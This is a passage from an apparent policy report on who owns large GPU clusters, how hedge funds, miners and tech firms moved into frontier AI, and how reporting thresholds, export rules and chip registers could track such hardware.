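When Meta moves GPUs from Reels to a language model, the same shareholders still own them. An investor may think the decision unwise but owns the same share of the result. The exchange between Tesla and X involved two companies with different sets of owners. High-Flyer's support for DeepSeek also went from one company to another, but High-Flyer was private, and its other owners were its own executives.

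The difference matters because a controller may own more of one company than another. Suppose someone owns 20 per cent of a listed firm and 50 per cent of a private one, and transfers $100 million of assets from the first to the second without payment. The controller loses $20 million and gains $50 million, while the listed firm's other shareholders lose $80 million. If the private firm gives something back later, as X did, the loss is smaller, but during a chip shortage a GPU today is worth more than the same GPU in six months.

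This does not show that Musk acted for this reason, and Tesla's shareholders may have gained from the chips going where they could be used. The usual safeguard is for directors with no interest in the other company to approve the deal and set a price. Neither the published emails nor Musk's reply mentions such approval.

Tesla committed $2 billion to Musk's AI company, xAI, in January 2026, and xAI merged with his rocket company, SpaceX, days later. BetaNews' *SpaceX Merges With xAI in Historic $1.25 Trillion Deal* (2026) describes an exchange of shares, so Tesla's $2 billion would have become roughly 0.16 per cent of the combined company. Tesla's shareholders would therefore gain a little if Grok succeeds, but much less than if Tesla had developed the model itself.

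Tesla and SpaceX are discussing a merger. Mint's *Tesla-SpaceX merger* reports that Musk owns about 20 per cent of Tesla and has 80 per cent of the votes at SpaceX. Each board has set up a special committee to negotiate. Musk says he is staying out of the talks, but *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026) reports that SpaceX has said any deal would need his approval. The committees had not reached an agreement by Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December 2026.

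Some investors doubt that Tesla's board is independent enough to bargain with Musk. The California pension fund Calpers voted against re-electing him and the chair, Robyn Denholm, who leads Tesla's committee, but shareholders re-elected both, according to The Business Times' *Tesla chair steers clear of SpaceX deal at annual meeting*. Much of the negotiation is about how many SpaceX shares each Tesla share is worth, and that ratio would have to reflect the value of each company's computing hardware, among many other things. After a merger, Musk could move GPUs between driving software and Grok as freely as Zuckerberg can between Reels and a language model.

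## What the cases share, and what they mean for who can build frontier models

Musk and Zuckerberg could redirect GPUs to language models because each controlled the companies that had ordered the chips. Other owners either had suitable chips but kept using them for trading, or had unsuitable chips and bought new ones. In the fifth column of the table, "None" means the firm appeared to have released no large general-purpose model by late 2026.

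| Firm | Hardware | Original use | Route into general AI | Years from purchase to first large model | What else was needed | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-Flyer | 10,000 A100s | trading and research | affiliate (DeepSeek) | 2 to 3 | newer H800s, trading profits, engineers | yes, or very close |
| Ubiquant | not public | trading | founders' institute (IQuest) | not known | researchers, millions of GPU-hours | no, but a large general model |
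| Wizard Quant | not public | trading | own laboratory | none | not known | no |
| XTX Markets | over 25,000 GPUs | trading | none | none | an owner who wanted to | no |
| Jane Street and HRT | tens of thousands of GPUs at Jane Street | trading | none | none | GPUs to spare | no |
| CoreWeave | graphics cards | Ethereum mining | rents out GPUs | about 5, on newer chips | loans, long contracts, a new fleet | customers build them |
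| Crusoe | bitcoin machines, gas generators | bitcoin mining | builds AI sites, rents out GPUs | does not apply | investors, new buildings, GPUs | customers build them |
| Core Scientific and other miners | bitcoin machines, grid connections | bitcoin mining | mostly lease out sites | does not apply | new buildings, tenants' GPUs | tenants serve developers |
| Meta | GPUs ordered in 2022, number unknown | ranking videos and ads | own models | about 2 | H100 clusters, AI researchers | yes |
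| Tesla | 12,000 H100s | driver assistance | exchange with X | not known | space and power at X | not known |

No frontier model is confirmed to have been trained on hardware that its owner bought for another purpose. DeepSeek used newer chips, H800s, for V3. Nobody has shown that the H100s used for Llama 3 came from Meta's order for Reels, or that the chips meant for Tesla were used for Grok. In every case where hardware bought for another purpose clearly led to a frontier developer, someone bought newer chips along the way.

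### Which conditions mattered

The table has only ten rows, while five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so the table can't prove that any one condition was decisive. Comparing the rows can still rule out some explanations.

Some firms moved into AI even though their original hardware was unsuitable for it. CoreWeave's mining cards and Crusoe's bitcoin machines were useless for large models, but both companies now supply leading developers. Suitable chips were also not enough to bring a firm into frontier AI, since XTX had about as many A100s as High-Flyer and did not make that move. The interconnect affected what a cluster could train more than whether its owner went into AI. High-Flyer's network was poor, but its engineers worked around that and then bought better machines.

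Control of the firm looks closer to necessary. Liang, Zuckerberg and Musk could each redirect hardware or money without persuading a sceptical majority of owners, and Ubiquant's founders could set up their own institute. But control isn't enough, since Gerko has the same control over XTX and kept the cluster for trading.

What a firm's GPUs could otherwise earn is a better predictor of their use in frontier AI than the firm's spare cash. Jane Street is far richer than High-Flyer was, but its traders want more GPU time than the firm has, whereas High-Flyer had GPU time to give away in 2022. CoreWeave had almost no spare cash and borrowed.

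Staff mattered a great deal to the firms that trained models and much less to the landlords. All the trading firms could hire people who make GPUs run fast, but XTX, Jane Street and HRT apparently had no group hired to build a language model. That absence was as much a result of their owners' decisions as a cause of them.

The remaining explanation is the owner's wish to build general AI, which is awkward because the main evidence for that wish is usually that he went on to pursue it. There is slightly more evidence for Liang, whose business partner remembered him talking about a 10,000-chip cluster before he was famous. Liang also had good timing, both with the American export rules and because he acted when 10,000 chips was still a lot.

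### The firms nobody wrote about

DeepSeek is famous, so journalists found out what High-Flyer had bought in 2021. Nobody does this for a firm that bought 3,000 GPUs to detect fraud, used them for four years and sold them. Any list of conditions for success that starts from DeepSeek therefore leaves out most of the firms that met the same conditions but did not build a frontier model.

The apparent odds can depend heavily on which firms are counted. High-Flyer was the only Chinese firm outside the technology industry known to have 10,000 GPUs, so counting only such firms gives a success rate of one in one, which is worthless as a forecast. Adding XTX, Jane Street and (probably) HRT makes it one in four. If another 12 such firms exist but haven't been publicized, it is one in 16.

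No public dataset is complete enough to establish the true number. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, including about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. To be included, a system must reach at least 1 per cent of the leading system's speed when it starts up. In March 2025 that meant 2,000 H100s or about 6,300 A100s, so most clusters owned by banks, carmakers or drug companies would have been too small. In 2022, Chinese owners stopped submitting their machines to the Top500, the main public ranking of supercomputers.

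Most of the missing cases are probably firms that never tried to train a frontier model, because a company that trains one usually wants customers or recruits to know. But unpublicized contributions are missing too. For example, High-Flyer sold its first cluster's cards second-hand, and there is no record of what the buyers did with them.

### How far the bar has risen

An A100 has a theoretical peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and an H100 about 989 trillion. High-Flyer's cluster was therefore worth:

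10,000 × 312 ÷ 989 ≈ 3,150 H100s

That was close to the top of the range in 2021. The table compares it with the leading systems that Pilz and colleagues list and with an estimate for late 2026.

| Date | Leading system | Speed in H100-equivalents | 10,000 A100s as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight (China) | 6,008 | 52% |
| June 2022 | Frontier (United States) | 14,566 | 22% |
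| June 2024 | Meta's H100 cluster | 24,576 | 13% |
| March 2025 | xAI's Colossus | 200,000 | 1.6% |
| November 2026 | largest site, on trend | about 1.2 million | 0.3% |

The first row overstates High-Flyer's computing power a little, because the firm probably had only about half of its A100s running in 2021 and the comparison ignores its slow network. It also overstates the AI computing power of OceanLight, a scientific machine whose processors Pilz and colleagues were unsure whether to count as AI chips. Even so, a hedge fund in Hangzhou was about to own a cluster with half the theoretical speed of the fastest system on the list. Less than four years later, Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and H200s, was over 60 times as fast as the fund's cluster.

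The last row is an extrapolation. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was 80,000 H100-equivalents. Twenty-seven months at that rate gives 80,000 × 2^(27/7), or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

Power capacity follows a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the site that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in November. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with 946 at Colossus 2 and 824 at Abilene. Fire-Flyer 2 drew just over 3. Epoch expects such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, so New Carlisle may have anything from 740 to 1,450 megawatts, and Colossus 2 could be larger. Growth has been faster than Pilz and colleagues forecast,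 as their trend put the first one-gigawatt system in mid-2027.

But a newcomer does not need to match the largest site. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned clusters were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. At that ratio, a frontier run in late 2026 would need about 120,000 H100-equivalents, not counting those used for experiments.

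### Which holdings could still matter

Few non-AI firms come near that number. The next table shows estimates of how long four clusters would need for two known amounts of training compute: the pre-training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro (9.7 × 10^24 FLOP) and Epoch AI's total for Grok 4 (5 × 10^26). The estimates assume that every chip in a cluster trains the same model at 30 per cent utilisation, with no network problems.

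| Holding | H100-equivalents | V4-Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s | 3,150 | 4 months | 17 years |
| XTX's 25,000 GPUs, if all were A100s | 7,900 | 7 weeks | 7 years |
| Tesla's Cortex (50,000 H100s and 16,000 H200s) | 66,000 | 6 days | 10 months |
| Jane Street's reported Crusoe contract | 94,000 to 150,000 | 3 to 4 days | 4 to 7 months |

The Jane Street row uses the earlier estimate that the contract would pay for 41,000 to 65,000 B300s, and counts each as 2.3 H100s. This figure is very rough, and the GPUs may not all be on one network. But it suggests that Jane Street could do a frontier pre-training run if it stopped using those chips for trading research for half a year. Tesla could do a smaller run. XTX's present cluster could pre-train a model like V4-Pro, but nothing much larger.

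A frontier developer needs compute for more than the final training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. It estimates OpenAI's total compute at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so the Crusoe contract would be 5 to 9 per cent of the total.

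Post-training needs far fewer GPUs than pre-training, as the 512 H800s used for R1 suggest. A firm with a few thousand GPUs can start from another developer's published model and skip pre-training, the most expensive stage. But the requirement for post-training is rising too, and Reflection needed 20 times as many GPUs for Beam as were used for R1.

A firm with an old cluster can also build narrower models, such as IQuest-Coder-V1, trading models, or models for biology or weather. The cluster remains useful for this work for years, and its lack of fast links matters less.

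Old clusters can also run finished models for users. At two bytes per parameter, V3 takes up 1,342 gigabytes, which requires 34 GPUs with 40 gigabytes each. One copy would therefore need five of High-Flyer's eight-GPU servers, and 1,250 servers could hold at most 250 copies. Each copy would have little memory left for users' conversations, and would answer more slowly and use more electricity per answer than a copy on newer machines. An owner who has already paid for the chips might still run such a service, though nobody would build one this way today.

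### Scattered holdings and growing concentration

One reason for optimism about outsiders is that much hardware is still outside the leading developers' control. Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence laboratory and xAI add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If this was less than half of the world's total, as Epoch tentatively believes, the total was over 12 million.

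Much of the rest belongs to companies that also rent to the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025. All other owners had 29 per cent of the total of 12 million H100-equivalents, or about 3.5 million, which is more than 1,000 clusters like High-Flyer's. That remainder includes xAI, the neoclouds and China's AI companies, so only a small part of it can belong to non-AI firms. Nobody knows how small, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) groups owners into large cloud companies, xAI and Chinese customers, with no separate category for firms such as traders or carmakers.

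The argument that compute is becoming more concentrated rests on the trend in these figures. The five companies' share rose from 63 per cent at the start of 2024 to 71 per cent in under two years, leaving 29 per cent for everyone else. Google alone has around a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three quarters of that is its own TPUs. OpenAI's compute supply grew roughly 17-fold in two years.

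Pilz and colleagues found that the private sector's share of AI supercomputer performance rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. "Private" here means owned by any company rather than by a government or university, so Fire-Flyer 2 and Colossus would both count as private. This popular statistic therefore shows the decline in the public share but not whether a few companies are squeezing out the others.

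The outsiders' hardware can grow even while their share of the world's total falls. It would have shrunk only if the total had grown by less than 28 per cent over those seven quarters, and the total almost certainly grew several times faster than that. More firms can therefore train something useful than in 2021, but they can't keep up with the leading systems. If the trends that Pilz and colleagues measured continue, the leading system in 2030 will cost about $200 billion in hardware, which is 87 years of XTX's 2025 profit or five years of Jane Street's trading revenue.

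Better methods partly make up for missing hardware. CSIS cites an Epoch estimate that algorithmic improvements cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance to a third each year. At that rate, V4-Pro, which was trained with about a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute, should be about three and a half years behind, but DeepSeek reported a gap of three to six months.

Several things could explain the difference. The figure for V4-Pro leaves out post-training, DeepSeek's engineers are better than average, and a developer's own estimate of its lag may be generous. American critics also point to distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, asserts that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models this way. Both committees' chairmen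 want tighter restrictions, and it is hard to separate distilled capabilities from original work. But if the committees are even partly right, some outsiders stay close to the frontier by drawing on models that other companies paid to develop.

On balance, the concentration view is right about the largest pre-training runs. Only a handful of the known non-AI holders could attempt one, and the best placed of them is renting the GPUs from a neocloud. The other view is more accurate for models just behind the frontier, where Ubiquant's founders produced a general model of V3's scale with a few thousand GPUs at most. Such models are still valuable, since many users don't need the best one. Owning chips is also a poor predictor of who can build frontier models, because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs, and an outsider with money and a good team can rent too. If the leading developers come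 to use most of the world's chips, which Epoch AI thinks could happen within a few years, there will be less spare capacity to rent, and the shrinking share will matter more.

### How open weights spread one firm's result

DeepSeek, Meta and IQuest Research have all published model weights, the parameter values a model has after training. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and train it further. DeepSeek-V3 took 54 days to pre-train, but a copy of its weights at one byte per parameter is 671 gigabytes, which takes about 90 minutes to download over a one-gigabit connection.

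Firms that never owned a cluster can therefore use models trained on another company's hardware. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on American servers for customer support. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash both told congressional investigators that they had not paid any Chinese developer. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot AI.

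*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60 per cent of the American traffic on OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests to whichever model they choose. According to the congressional report, such figures could greatly understate the use of Chinese models because they leave out companies that run the models on their own servers. They could also overstate it, because people use OpenRouter to shop around, and a large company with a direct contract with OpenAI has no reason to do that.

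Much of the appeal of Chinese models is their price. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, though the congressional report does not calculate what it costs a company to run an open model itself. Uren finds the report vague about the security risks and thinks the larger danger is that American developers lose the market to models that are good enough and much cheaper. DoorDash told the committees that it treats all output from these models as untrusted.

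Publishing a model's weights does not give other companies the means to build the next model. A company that downloads V4-Pro gets none of DeepSeek's GPUs, training data or staff, and depends on DeepSeek to publish V5. The House committees believe that the "monetization phase has begun", meaning that Chinese developers are starting to charge for what they first gave away. The developers could not recall weights already in circulation, but those weights would gradually fall behind newer models.

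### Private clusters as national assets

China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted major breakthroughs in AI by 2025. DeepSeek delivered one that January, using hardware that the hedge fund High-Flyer had bought for its own purposes. There is no public evidence that any ministry asked High-Flyer to build a cluster or found an AI laboratory.

The state took an interest afterwards. According to CSIS, Liang was among the technology executives who met Xi Jinping on 17 February 2025, four weeks after the release of R1. In 2026 the national AI fund became the only outside investor with a vote at DeepSeek. The House committees describe open-weight publication as a deliberate, state-funded Chinese strategy. That may be accurate for the years since R1, but it does not describe DeepSeek's origins well, because Liang was publishing models before the government showed any public interest in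 him.

For a state, a large private cluster is something like an option. It costs the public nothing, its owner maintains it, and it may later prove useful. A government can make such clusters more likely by letting firms import chips, connect to the grid and keep their profits. It cannot count on any particular cluster, since most owners will do what Gerko has done. Rival governments face the same uncertainty. In 2021 an American official trying to identify Chinese firms that might build a frontier model would have looked at Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent rather than the hedge fund High-Flyer.

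It can be unclear which country a cluster is an asset to. XTX is a London firm, and its newest data centre is in Finland. A government has the most power over machines on its own territory, but the engineers and users may be elsewhere. Once the owner publishes a model's weights, other countries benefit too, as when American companies got V3 on the same terms as Chinese ones.

### Military use of DeepSeek's models

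In June 2025 a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official said this went beyond letting the military use published models. The official also said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and related organisations, and that the company had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. Reuters could not verify the records, according to the full text in NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. DeepSeek did not answer questions about its privacy practices or its chips.

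China's Defence Ministry rejected the story at its next press briefing. *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use* (Jiang, 2025), a short article in the state-run China Daily, quotes the ministry's spokesman calling the accusation "slander and smear". It does not quote him addressing the procurement records or any other detail.

John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, repeated the claim in a January 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary (summarised in House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026). He wrote that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical support and that PLA systems now incorporated DeepSeek's models. Nvidia had described the relationship as a way to promote the AI ecosystem and improve its own products. Chipmakers normally support large customers, and this support doesn't show that Nvidia knew of any military use.

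The most specific evidence came that November, when the two House committees published details of PLA purchasing notices. As IANS reports them, the notices that named DeepSeek covered several kinds of work:

- In January 2026 the military sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen.
- In May it asked for comments on a project to run four Chinese model families on an internal network without internet access, for writing software and building AI agents.
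- On 2 July it wanted DeepSeek or Qwen to help write and check medical records and assist with clinical decisions.
- On 10 July it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network for training, where the model was to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

These notices are good evidence that the PLA wants to use DeepSeek's models. They record what a buyer asked for, which doesn't prove delivery, and the committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. The notices also don't show that the company helped, because a contractor can install an open-weight model on an isolated military network without DeepSeek's consent or knowledge. The claim of active support still rests mainly on the unnamed official, who may have had intelligence that the public can't examine.

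The same notices named models from Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The committees' evidence of direct contact concerned another developer, Zhipu. People associated with a PLA cyber unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, but the committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu.

Washington has treated DeepSeek more strictly than other Chinese developers in one respect. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that a Department of Homeland Security order already keeps DeepSeek's technology out of federal civilian agencies. The Pentagon separately lists companies that it believes aid China's military. *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD to list* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) names Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as the leading AI companies on the June 2026 version and does not mention DeepSeek. The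 list covers only companies that operate in the United States, directly or indirectly, so a company's absence would not mean that the Pentagon had cleared it of aiding China's military.

Chinese military researchers have also used models from outside China. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported that they had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train defence systems. Neither company publishes the weights of its leading models, so withholding weights did not prevent this kind of use.

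## Whether governments could see such hardware: reporting rules, customer checks and chip tracking

In 2021, an American official would have found little about High-Flyer's cluster in government records, because Chinese civilian buyers needed no licence to import A100s and nobody had to report owning them. Governments have since adopted or proposed rules on large clusters, large training runs, cloud customers and individual chips. Each kind of rule can be tested against High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s, XTX's 25,000 GPUs, the capacity Jane Street rents and the fleet of a neocloud such as CoreWeave.

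### Reports of large clusters

President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, EO 14110, came closest to covering owners in every industry. It directed the Commerce Department to require any company, person or organisation that acquired or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power (Federal Register, 2023). The requirement applied regardless of how the cluster was used, so a trading firm would have had the same duty as an AI developer.

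Until Commerce wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, on a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. High-Flyer's cluster had:

10,000 × 312 × 10^12 ≈ 3.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s

High-Flyer had about 1/32 of the computing power needed to reach the order's threshold, which would have taken about 320,000 A100s or 101,000 H100s. The order did not say which number format to use. An A100 does twice as many operations per second with 8-bit integers, but even by that count High-Flyer would have had only about 1/16 of the required computing power.

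| Holding | Peak speed (16-bit FLOP/s) | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| High-Flyer, 10,000 A100s | 3.1 × 10^18 | 3% |
| XTX, 25,000 GPUs | 7.8 × 10^18 if all A100s, 2.5 × 10^19 if all H100s | 8% to 25% |
| Jane Street's reported Crusoe contract | 0.9 to 1.5 × 10^20 | 93% to 148% |
| CoreWeave, 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024 | 2.5 × 10^20 if all H100s | 250% |

The last two rows overstate how effective the order would have been, because the threshold applied to a single data centre. CoreWeave had 32 data centres, and an average one would have reached only 8 per cent of the threshold. Jane Street's figure is a rough estimate from the value of the contract, and the chips may be on several sites. It is also unclear whether a tenant "possesses" a cluster owned by a cloud company.

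In September 2024 Commerce proposed a detailed rule (Federal Register, 2024) that kept the 10^20 threshold but raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second. High-Flyer's servers had 200-gigabit connections, so its cluster would have been exempt at any size. Owners would have reported every quarter and included their plans for the next six months, so the government could have learned about a cluster before anyone switched it on. But the rule would have covered only American citizens, residents and companies, and people in the United States, so it would not have reached High-Flyer in Hangzhou or XTX's parent company in London.

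The Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and described them all as well-resourced technology companies. It had also sent a mandatory survey in January 2024, but only to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. Officials were trying to learn more about known AI developers, so they would have found a hedge fund with a large cluster only by accident.

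President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Commerce did not finish the rule. The power to collect the information came from the Defense Production Act, so a later president could require the reports again without a new law, as long as that act stays in force.

A reporting threshold low enough to cover High-Flyer would be workable. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the world had roughly 12 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If every chip were in a cluster as fast as High-Flyer's, there would be about 3,800 clusters to report. The real number would be lower because many chips are in much larger clusters. Commerce expected its rule to take companies 5,000 hours a year in total, or at least 333 hours each. At that rate, 3,800 reports would take about 1.3 million hours a year, or about 630 full-time employees. A form that asked only for the owner, size and location would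 take far less time, since Commerce's questions were mostly about the safety and security of AI models.

A better objection is that nearly all these reports would concern harmless users, such as drug companies, universities and film studios. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for more government oversight of computing power but accepts this point. It recommends leaving out small-scale and non-AI computing and revising the thresholds regularly.

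That would suit High-Flyer's case if the threshold rose with the speed of the largest cluster. A threshold set at a tenth of the leading system's speed would have equalled about 1,900 A100s in June 2021 and, if the trend continues, would equal about 120,000 H100s in late 2026. High-Flyer would have had to report its cluster when it was new and unusual, and could have stopped once it was neither. A fixed threshold of 10^20 operations per second was far above the speed of Meta's 24,576-GPU cluster, the leading system in June 2024, but would be only about a twelfth of the estimated speed of the leading system in late 2026.

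### Thresholds for training runs

Most thresholds in laws now in force or about to take effect are based on training compute rather than hardware. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that amount or learning that it will. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

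| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 (EU) | Share of 10^26 (California, New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQuest-Q1 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 26% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% | 10% |
| Llama 3 (405 billion parameters) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% | 38% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 5,000% | 500% |

DeepSeek-V3 fell below all three thresholds, and none of these duties applied yet when DeepSeek trained it. V4-Pro is just under the European threshold on pre-training alone. The EU also counts later training, so V4-Pro would exceed the threshold if post-training added a little over 3 per cent more compute, which is likely.

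The European Commission's guidance also gives a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and V3 is well above it. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to document their training compute and energy use for the authorities, but those who publish their weights under a free licence are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. DeepSeek published V3's weights and disclosed its GPU-hours anyway.

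None of these laws requires a firm to report how many chips it owns. At 30 per cent utilisation and with no network problems, High-Flyer's cluster would have needed about four months to reach 10^25 FLOP and 3.4 years to reach 10^26. Until its owner started a large enough run, nobody would have had to notify the Commission about the cluster, whether it was in Hangzhou or Paris. High-Flyer had its A100s for about two years before it founded DeepSeek, and a training threshold would have given regulators no warning in that time.

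These laws do not cover trading models, however much computing they use, because a model that forecasts prices is not general-purpose. If XTX's 25,000 GPUs were all A100s and ran all year at 30 per cent utilisation, they would perform about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, but that work is spread over many models. The EU's rules also generally exclude models that a firm uses only for its own internal processes.

California's law puts extra duties on frontier developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates under common control, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. If Jane Street set up a laboratory that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, the firm's trading revenue would bring the laboratory under those duties from the start, even if the laboratory had sold nothing.

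### Customer checks for rented computing

A know-your-customer rule requires a seller or cloud provider to identify its customers. EO 14110 ordered Commerce to propose such rules for American cloud companies. The rules would have required these companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks, and their foreign resellers to keep records of each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses. Commerce published a proposal in January 2024 but had apparently not finalized it by late 2026.

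Under the order's default definition, a model was reportable only if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations and on a cluster above the 10^20 threshold. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on an American cloud, nobody would have had to report the run. The identity checks would still have left a record of the customer, which could have helped an investigator who already knew what to look for.

These rules also miss owned hardware, because a firm that owns its chips has no cloud provider to check its identity. High-Flyer and XTX both bought their chips, which can be cheaper for heavy users than renting. Jane Street rents, but it is an American firm and the proposal applied to foreign customers.

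By late 2026 the American government was more worried about Chinese companies renting chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that these companies could not legally buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent them in data centres elsewhere, and that such data centres multiplied in South-East Asia. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule against such rentals, which took effect three days later.

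The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows that the site will provide significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across sites that work together as one. The unit is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits:

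H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800, so the limit is about 760 chips

A100: 312 × 16 ≈ 5,000, so the limit is about 2,400 chips

This threshold is about 133 times lower than the one in Biden's order. High-Flyer's cluster would have been more than four times the size of the lower threshold, and the 2,048 H800s that trained V3 would have been 2.7 times its size. If a Chinese company tried to rent a cluster equivalent to either one in Malaysia today, its supplier would need a licence.

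The rule also pressures exporters to check their customers' customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says an exporter should keep records of the data centre's own checks, including who directly or indirectly owns its clients. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. Companies that already provide this much computing power to Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence.

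Unusually, the rule covers changes of use. A data centre that imports chips for European customers and later rents them to a Chinese company needs permission at that point. When an owner's plans change after the purchase, as in the earlier sections, this is much more useful than a check at the time of sale.

But commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that such systems do not pose the same threat to national security. However, Meta probably reused its ranking clusters for language models, and a Chinese video platform could do the same with exempt chips. The platform would then need a licence, but the data centre's operator would have to notice the change. Operators can see how much power and network capacity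 a tenant uses, but they cannot easily tell what kind of model it is training.

The rule may also have legal problems. The bureau had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported a bill to give it this authority. A court might ask why the bureau needed the bill if it already had the authority. Congress could settle the question through the AI Overwatch Act, which has its own provisions on remote access and was one of three chip bills attached to the annual defence bill in December 2026.

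### A register of chips

Sastry and colleagues propose an international register of AI chips, in which makers and sellers would record each chip and every change of owner. They argue that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects that officials can count and because a handful of companies make nearly all the advanced ones.

No government appears to keep a register like this, although some have parts of one. Export-licence records list chips sent to countries for which the United States requires a licence. In November 2026 it extended that requirement to countries including Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt there, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that they must report monthly. Malaysia plans to make data centres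 disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

A full chip register would have recorded High-Flyer's purchase if it tracked chips past the first buyer. High-Flyer bought ordinary PCIe cards, which Nvidia often sells through distributors and server makers, so Nvidia's own sales list might have shown only one of those companies as the buyer. The register would also need to track resales, because High-Flyer sold its first cluster's cards second-hand. XTX's chips would be listed under XTX's name, but the chips Jane Street rents would be listed under CoreWeave or Crusoe unless the register also covered large leases.

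A new register would omit chips sold before it began unless their owners declared them. The gap would matter less each year as old chips fell further behind the leading systems, but it would still matter for several years because old chips can train useful models.

Trading firms might also object that their hardware is a trade secret. This objection is weak for chip counts, since XTX and Jane Street advertise theirs to attract staff. Commerce's 2024 proposal would also have kept owners' answers confidential.

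The objection is stronger against plans to check what the chips are doing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that software built into each chip should occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory. The owner would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would use them to establish how the model in a snapshot was produced. XTX would therefore have to let a government check its models, which are its main asset. Shavit says the checks can be designed to keep models, data and training settings confidential, but that parts of the method still need research.

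Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Suppose XTX secretly used 2,048 of its 25,000 GPUs for a forbidden training run, and inspectors looked at the snapshots on *s* chips picked at random. The chance that they would miss the run is:

(1 − 2,048/25,000)^*s*

With 35 chips this is about 5 per cent. But inspectors could examine every other chip and find nothing if the 2,048 GPUs were in a building they didn't know about. So Shavit also wants governments to monitor the chip supply chain, so that nobody can build up a large untracked stock.

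### Checking where a chip is

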